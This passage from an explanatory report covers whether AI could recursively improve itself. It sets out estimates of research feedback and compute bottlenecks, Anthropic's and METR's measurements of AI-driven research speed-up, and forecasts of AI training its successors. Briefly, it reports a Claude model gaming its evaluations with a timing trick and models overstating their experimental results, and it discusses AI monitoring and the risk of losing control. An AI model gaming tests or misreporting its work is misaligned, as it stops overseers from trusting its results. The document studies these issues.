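| 4th | 1.5 | 256× | 34 | 4× |

If r is 2, software becomes 256 times as efficient in less than two years and, in theory, infinitely efficient at the end of the second year. Progress would stop before then, because any intelligent behaviour needs some minimum amount of computing. If r is 0.5, progress continues, but a fourfold gain takes more than seven years. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year.

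An r slightly above 1 counts as an explosion in the model but might not feel like one. If r is 1.07, each doubling takes about 95% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the pace of progress takes more than ten years to double. If the first takes a month, the pace doubles in less than a year. The speed of research when AI takes over can therefore matter as much as r.

The model also shows why Amodei's rising percentages can't settle the argument. While AI is still taking over tasks from people, research speeds up regardless of the value of r, because the workforce is growing. A gain that climbs from 5% to 20% to 40% fits both an r of 2 and an r of 0.5, but with an r of 0.5 research would slow down again once AI had taken over all the tasks it could.

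### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that AI software has lately become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the number of doublings in efficiency by the number of doublings in staff gives an r of 1.07.

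Others have tried the same thing with different data. Ege Erdil and colleagues looked at computer chess, which has decades of records. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought used computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Ho and Whitfill covered both vision and language in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Daniel Eth and Davidson compared several areas in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

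| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |

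Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The data are also rough. Tadepalli's staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the main efficiency figures cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress also differ by a factor of ten between sources.

Tadepalli's deeper objection is that the model treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. This implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A million copies of a mediocre AI might likewise never have the crucial idea.

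So Tadepalli adds a condition. AI software must still become more efficient fast enough, but the share of research that only people can do must also shrink fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks from METR's time horizons, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. On the central estimates, AI easily meets this condition and barely meets the one on efficiency. Both hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the uncertain numbers. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the ranges for those numbers come from weak historical data. In the model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

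### Whether chips hold it back

All these versions of the model leave out computing power, which AI researchers constantly run short of. They need it because they usually have to train an AI model to find out whether an idea works. A larger AI workforce on the same chips has more ideas but no more computing power to test them.

Ho and Whitfill show how much difference this makes. If computing power (K) counts for two-thirds of what research needs and labour (L) for one-third, research effort is K^(2/3) · L^(1/3), and doubling the labour raises it by only 26%. Labour's one-third share in effect divides r by three, so an r of 1.89 becomes 0.63 and the loop fades. Only an estimate above 3, near the top of Forethought's range, would stay above 1.

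In that formula, labour can replace computing power to a moderate degree, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1. Substitution could be easier than this if careful thought lets researchers skip most experiments, or harder if every good idea eventually needs a large test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to measure σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond to cheaper computing by buying much more of it per employee, labour and computing are probably good substitutes.

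By that measure σ is 2.58, which would let AI labour substitute for chips. When Whitfill and Wu instead count only experiments large enough to be informative about the best models, which need more computing power as models grow, they estimate σ at −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra labour is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

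Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a different objection, that the ceiling on output may be high even if chips and labour are poor substitutes. In the production function with θ, unlimited labour only doubles output when θ is −1, but multiplies it by 2⁵, or about 30, when θ is −0.2. At 30 times the usual rate, ten years of software progress would take four months. A bottleneck like that would eventually end an intelligence explosion but do little to prevent one. Epoch AI, which argues the other side, agrees that the answer depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each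 other, and says it knows of no good estimate.

The dispute is partly about whether small experiments are good enough. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies this as a central disagreement. AI researchers can rely on thousands of cheap tests if improvements that work on small models also work on large ones, but those tests would not reveal an improvement that halves the cost of training a large model and does nothing for a small one.

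Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of improvements of the second kind may explain much of the measured efficiency gain. It also suggests that most software progress might come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. Both points make past progress a doubtful guide to what a large AI workforce could do with a fixed supply of chips. But Epoch AI also thinks some earlier studies underestimated how fast software has improved, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

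The same disagreement appears in estimates of how much more productive staff would have to become to double overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that its own staff would need roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about a fortyfold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about fivefold. If labour counts for a third of research, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, it would be eightfold, since 8^(1/3) is 2. If Anthropic is right, chips are already a severe limit, and even enormously productive researchers would add little.

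Chips don't have to stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a second loop in which better technology makes the economy richer and the extra money pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years, which is extremely fast for an economy, though slow for an intelligence explosion.

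METR's economists examined the possible bottlenecks, including data, training and experiments, and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair given such thin data, though an acceleration that stops after a few months is equally hard to rule out.

### Whether the 2024 limits apply to AI research

AI research doesn't need cells, animals, patients or ethics committees, so it mostly avoids the delays that dominate medicine. But Amodei also listed hardware and slow software among his limiting factors.

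Chips and power are the nearest equivalent to his particle accelerator. He told Patel that it takes a year or two to build data centres and reserve the computing power. An AI company that suddenly had a million brilliant researchers would therefore have to work with roughly the chips it had already ordered. It could still get more out of them, because more efficient software lets a company repeat last year's experiments with a fraction of the computing power, whereas biologists can't make a mouse age faster by understanding it better. This advantage disappears if researchers always need experiments close to the size of the newest model, because better software then reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the final training run by the same proportion, and the company can run no more experiments per model than before.

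Developers would also still have to wait for training and testing. If these take at least two months per model, there can be at most six generations a year, however capable each one is. Developers can avoid part of the wait by updating an existing model instead of training one from scratch. AI could also shorten the runs, but they would still take some time.

The argument about physical limits therefore applies to AI research too, but less strongly. It is a good reason to doubt that AI could go from human level to godlike in an afternoon, but a much weaker reason to expect AI research to take as long as drug development. It also doesn't establish whether the ceiling is twice today's pace or thirty times. The claim in footnote 10 is sound for science outside AI, where Amodei applied it, but we can't use it to predict how fast AI itself will improve.

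Some readers think Amodei was too confident about the limits on progress even outside AI. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter argues that there may be ways round most of his bottlenecks, and that people have never put anything like that much intellectual labour into looking for them. The objection is reasonable, though he accepted that AI would find ways round many of these limits over time.

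### Three futures

*When AI builds itself* describes three ways this could go. In the first, which Anthropic considers unlikely, the trend stalls. This could happen because chips or electricity run short, or because more data and computing power don't produce good research judgement. If judgement is the obstacle, developers would need a new idea as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models. Even if progress stalled, Anthropic expects that today's models would change the economy a great deal as people learned to use them.

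In the second future, AI does most AI development while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future, and imagines a company of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Those numbers are possible only if the human role is very small. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions and judging results make up 5% of the original work and people do them no faster, the company can become at most 20 times as productive. A hundredfold gain requires that share to be 1% or less, and a thousandfold gain requires 0.1% or less. People would have to make far fewer decisions for each piece of work or use AI to decide much faster, and at some point they would only be approving what AI had already chosen.

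The third future is full recursive self-improvement. People move to checking and overseeing the work, and the pace of progress depends on how much computing power is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use less of it. This is the future in which Anthropic is least sure whether AI would stay safe. Models might be better than people at keeping AI safe, or small faults might grow as each model builds the next.

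The usual objection to this future is that choosing the right problems matters most, and that AI is still worse at it than good researchers. Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. The Transformer was one, but such ideas come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This reply works for steady progress but is less convincing for an explosion, which would quickly use up the routine improvements and then need the rare ideas more often.

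Progress could also become explosive before AI can do all the research itself. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the work, but progress still explodes if their share shrinks fast enough. Progress in the second future might therefore be nearly as fast as in the third, even with people nominally in charge of the research. Not everyone takes the scenarios at face value. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account.

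Even in the third future, Anthropic expects drug trials, elections and other slow processes to continue largely at their usual pace, and to determine how fast most people's lives change.

Computer security would be an exception, because both attackers and defenders work on computers. In its first weeks, Anthropic's Project Glasswing used a Claude model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Fixing flaws has now replaced finding them as the slow part of defence.

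## What Anthropic's measurements of its own speed-up show

How quickly AI research could feed on itself depends partly on how much faster AI already makes it. Anthropic's published figures range from a 26% share of the work to a 52-fold speed-up, and they are easy to misread because they measure four different things:

1. The share of the work that AI does, such as the share of code it writes.
2. Output per person, or uplift, which is how many times more an employee produces with AI than without it.
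3. The speed of research, meaning how soon a company finds its next improvement.
4. The speed of progress in the models, meaning how fast new models get better.

A gain usually shrinks down this list. If AI writes nine-tenths of an engineer's code, she still has to decide what to build and check that it works, so she produces perhaps twice as much. Her team may find improvements only one and a half times as fast, because it still has to wait for experiments. The models' progress speeds up by even less, because part of it comes from training on more chips, which faster engineers don't supply.

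| Quantity | Anthropic's figures for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of the work | Over 80% of merged code (May); Claude leads 26% of AI research and development (August) |
| Output per person | 8 times as much merged code per engineer (second quarter); a median estimate of 4 times the output (March) |
| Speed of research | A 52-fold speed-up of a test program; 97% of a performance gap closed; a better next step in 64% of selected moments |
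| Speed of progress in the models | Faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (August) |

The research figures come from tests of what Claude can do. They suggest that research could go faster, but none directly measures the speed-up.

### The share of the work that Claude does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and automatic tools wrote some of the rest.

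In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. The forecast was much too early for the software industry as a whole. Anthropic came closer, especially on the count that includes scripts. But its leaders' figure of 90% and the measured 80% both fall short of "essentially all", and the 80% dates from two months after the one-year deadline.

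The forecast also mattered less than it sounded. In a post about it, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code.

Anthropic's September measurements cover research as well as code. The company used an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

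To produce these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most specific tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

A Claude model may be too generous or too harsh in judging how much Claude contributed. If its bias stays the same, the trend is more reliable than the level. But even the trend is hard to interpret, because many tasks may have been just below the "leads" level in February, and a modest improvement would then have raised them all to it at once. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the figures and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation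 plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the tasks, but people usually hand over the easiest tasks first.

AI also does much of the supervising. IT之家 reports that in August Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors read finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly 50 of which go to a person.

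A 26% share can't produce a large speed-up by itself. If Claude took over 26% of everyone's working time and nothing else changed, staff would finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

### How much more each person produces

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The article's introduction instead compares the 2026 output with 2021 to 2025, which can't give exactly the same multiple because output was already rising in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

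Thomas Kwa wrote the METR note that estimated a 2.8-fold productivity gain from an eightfold increase in code. Others at METR disagree with it, but his argument is still useful. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every line needed a fixed amount of planning and discussion, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much, so they must now spend less time on other work for each line. METR's calculation puts the productivity gain above twofold under every standard assumption about how coding and other work combine.

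The gain is much smaller if AI's code is wordier than a person's. At ten lines for every three, eight times as many lines is only 2.4 times as much useful code. In the formula that gave 2.8, productivity then rises by a factor of

2.4^0.5 ≈ 1.55

Extra code can also be well written but not very useful. One reader of Kwa's note replied that developers can now try out more product ideas in code, but find good ones about as often as before.

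Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is about as good now, though not all of them agree. Anthropic also had Claude review past changes to its software, and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic's gain was more reliable software, which is worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

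Asking people about their output avoids the problem of counting lines. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

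Redwood Research points out that "four times" could mean several things. It could mean that this week's tasks would take four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI helps as much as having everyone think, write and hold meetings at four times their normal speed, which is a far stronger claim. The first can be true without the second, because people choose tasks partly because AI is good at them and would choose differently without it. Redwood's best guess for the second measure was about 1.55 times in spring 2026, and it thought well-informed employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4.

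Anthropic's earlier surveys had the same problem and fewer respondents. Sixteen employees estimated how much Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. Some of that spread may be real, but the employees may also have interpreted the question differently. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

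METR had good reason to doubt people's estimates. In its 2025 trial, which Patel raised with Amodei, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards still thought it had made them about 20% faster. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. Their mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because Anthropic's poll relies on the same kind of judgement.

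METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) says this probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

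METR has since found a way to run a trial without asking anyone to give up AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives an already trained model further training). They were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

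The result is fairly close to the estimates from Anthropic's staff, which were about 2.5 times for Opus 4.6 and 4 times for Mythos Preview, a ratio of 1.6. This is only a rough check because the models and questions differ. But people may be better at comparing two AI models than at imagining their work without AI. The pilot also covered just one task, of a kind that AI is especially good at.

### Running experiments towards a set goal

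Anthropic gives every new Claude model a similar task. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

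Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training runs would gain far less. A threefold or 52-fold speed-up is therefore useful mainly for comparing models. The comparison with people is less exact, because a person who spent a month on the program might speed it up far more than fourfold. Models can also cheat on tests of this kind. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the report that Anthropic published with the model, lists a trick with the timing of the training test among the model's new ways of gaming its evaluations.

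The April project in which Claude agents designed every experiment had a less mechanical goal. Anthropic wanted to know whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The low end of the scale was the weak model's own performance. The high end was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap it closes:

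share closed = (result − low end) / (high end − low end)

If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the well-trained strong one got 80%, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap.

Two researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents had far more time than the researchers, since two people working full-time for a week put in only about 80 hours, but the extra time was cheap at about $22 an hour.

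The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is a serious weakness, because the research was meant to find something that works on large models. A team of agents that tries hundreds of ideas against one score will tend to find some that suit that particular test. People still had to check whether a high score reflected a real improvement.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in its employees' everyday work. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation, and in about two hours it found the one debugging setting that caused the crashes, which would normally take a person two or three days. Another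 Claude model grades whether each session succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large rise.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic's 76% is for sessions in which an employee gives directions, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Success rates at both companies at least doubled in about half a year.

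OpenAI's results also vary a lot by type of work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those writing the software that runs models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it could sell that computing power to customers, so it must think its researchers' use of it is valuable.

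The results of METR's tests of public models agree with Anthropic's on this kind of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. They also find that time horizons are doubling slightly faster than Anthropic reported in June, when it put the doubling time at about four months.

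### Research taste

Anthropic and outside researchers also agree that AI is weaker at choosing what to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic says large gaps remain, and calls research taste a human advantage "for now". The two sides disagree more about how fast the gaps are closing.

Anthropic's main evidence comes from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude. Anthropic found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It then showed various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

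Since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake, 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong in a share q of all such moments, Claude's overall win rate is

w = 0.64·q + 0.20·(1 − q)

This reaches 50% only if q is about 0.68, so Claude's judgement would beat the researchers' overall only if they went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. If they went wrong one time in five, Claude's judgement would beat theirs 29% of the time.

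The judge's hindsight distorts both results. When the researcher took a wrong turn, the judge could see that it had failed, but nobody had tried Claude's alternative, which might have failed too. When the researcher chose well, the judge compared Claude's suggestion with a choice already known to have worked. Claude's true rates are therefore probably below 64% in the first case and above 20% in the second. The sample is also small enough that chance alone could move the 64% by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement since November is likely but not certain.

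Even so, Claude could be useful as a second opinion. A researcher who asks for its suggestion and recognises when it is better than their own would avoid some mistakes, although recognising that takes judgement too.

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving riddles about language. This is possible, but AI has plenty of written explanations of jokes to learn from. Researchers seldom write down why they abandoned an idea, and they may not know for years whether they were right.

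The outside tests are less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models had a score to improve, as Anthropic's agents did when they closed 97% of their gap, so a clear goal was evidently not enough when reaching it required a new idea.

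The test was demanding, because most human researchers would also fail to match a leading new method when asked to. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The more worrying finding may be that the models' reports exaggerated their results. If a company's AI runs experiments and overstates the results, the company's researchers have to check the work themselves or risk building on mistakes.

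Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents managed all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both sets of results. Two questions are too few for a success rate, but the outcome shows how little models' nearly maximum scores on CORE-Bench can mean. In that test, which Anthropic cites, AI has to reproduce published results from the original code and data, so somebody else has already decided what is worth finding out.

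People outside Anthropic divide the work with Claude in much the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically decided what to do, while Claude decided how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If this holds for AI research, better models will help the best researchers most, and a company won't be able to replace them with beginners using good AI.

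Anthropic's staff appear to agree. *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that only one of 18 staff surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. That is consistent with the fourfold estimate, since a tool can make people much faster without being able to do their jobs. In its report on a later model, Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

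METR's November results are a little more favourable to Anthropic's view, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The evidence supports the claim that AI's research judgement is getting better, but it isn't enough to predict when that judgement will match a strong researcher's.

### The pace of progress in the models

Uplift speeds up model progress only indirectly, and Anthropic's estimates of the effect have changed a lot during 2026. The company first published them in its system cards, the reports on abilities and risks it releases with new models. In the Mythos Preview card, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take fortyfold uplift.

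Redwood Research gets its much lower figure, about fivefold, from two formulas:

R = u^0.55

P = (2/3)·R + 1/3

Here u is how many times faster staff work, R is the resulting speed of research when computing power for experiments stays the same, and P is the speed of overall progress. The one-third is progress from larger training runs, which uplift doesn't affect.

| Uplift, u | Speed of research, R | Speed of progress, P |
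|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

A true fourfold uplift would thus nearly double the pace of progress, while Redwood's own guess of 1.55 would increase it by less than a fifth. Redwood finds any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. The exponent would have to be about 0.25 for a fortyfold uplift to no more than double the pace, and a fourfold uplift would then increase it by about 28%. This isn't far from the 15 to 20% that Amodei guessed in February, so he and the system card were roughly consistent.

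Both now look too low. Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests into one number. With Mythos Preview, the index's slope rose to between 1.86 and 4.3 times its earlier value, which Anthropic credited to human research. In its public August risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, that put the central estimate just under 2 and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close to 2 the company thought the speed-up was.

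After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

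METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI by itself makes it about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the explanation isn't faster growth in the computing power used for training.

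Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, may explain some of the rest. They spread in 2025, and Epoch AI found that they have improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eleven months into METR's 19-month comparison period. If Anthropic's progress ran at a speed of 1 until then and 2.5 afterwards, the average for the whole period would be about 1.6. Continuing at 2.5 would then look like a 1.5-fold acceleration, even if nothing had changed since October. METR's estimate is higher, and METR saw internal evidence that outsiders can't. But part of the apparent doubling could come from this earlier change.

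The result also depends on which models METR includes. With models from every developer, the acceleration is only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz adds that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same. That is much harder to argue when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those models.

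Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment and had the right to disclose that there were redactions, which makes its judgement more credible than the company's alone. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. CSET had already complained that public knowledge of AI's role in AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

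If METR is right about the doubling, AI must be helping staff a great deal. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that some progress comes from more computing power, so the discovery of better methods must have sped up by two to three times. If those discoveries depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, the uplift must be the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. She settles on about ten times because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times.

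Cotra finds the match between ten and twelve striking, but the twelve is also self-reported. A tenfold uplift is also hard to fit with Claude leading only 26% of the work. Even if those tasks took staff no time, staff would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. That may be possible for work that is mostly coding, but it is much less plausible for discussing results or deciding what to try next. Staff may instead have moved to different work that suits AI better, in which case adding up the old tasks gives the wrong answer. Or the uplift may be smaller than ten, and progress may depend on it more than Cotra assumes.

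The system card's fortyfold requirement looks wrong. Staff report far less uplift than that, yet progress seems to have roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The requirement could still be right if METR has overestimated AI's part in the acceleration, but Anthropic's own later figures support METR's. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system cards had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times before METR arrived at 1.9. Outside forecasters also underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year.

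The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

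News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified METR's estimate to the claim that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that tests like those in the AECI can score. Nobody has a comparable index for research taste. If taste is improving more slowly, Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast without halving the time it needs to reach one that can develop its successor alone.

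## The decision on letting AI train its successors

Once an AI can develop its successor alone, somebody has to choose whether to let it. In a December 2025 interview with Booth, Kaplan said that humanity would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. This could lead to a beneficial intelligence explosion or cause people to lose control.

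Kaplan was optimistic about keeping AI in line with human interests until it is about as capable as people. He worried about what happens afterwards, when an AI as clever as its makers builds a cleverer one, which then helps to build the next. One danger is that people lose control of the AI or no longer know what it is doing. "Once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know," he said. The other danger is that someone who controls an AI far better than people at science and technology uses it to seize power.

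He also told Booth that progress might stop and that today's AI might be the best there will ever be, though he didn't expect this.

### What each forecast is about

Kaplan predicted when people will have to decide whether to let AI train its successors, while Amodei and Clark have predicted when AI will be able to do that work.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, December 2025 | People decide whether to let AI train itself | 2027 to 2030 | None given |
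| Amodei, January 2026 | One generation of AI builds the next on its own | As early as January 2027 to January 2028 | None given ("may be") |
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor with no human involvement | By the end of 2027 | 30% |
| Clark, May 2026 | The same | By the end of 2028 | About 60% or more |

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that this point might be only one to two years away. Clark (2026) gave probabilities for it and explained them in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter. He didn't expect it to happen in 2026, but thought somebody might demonstrate it within a year or two with a smaller model, which costs much less to train.

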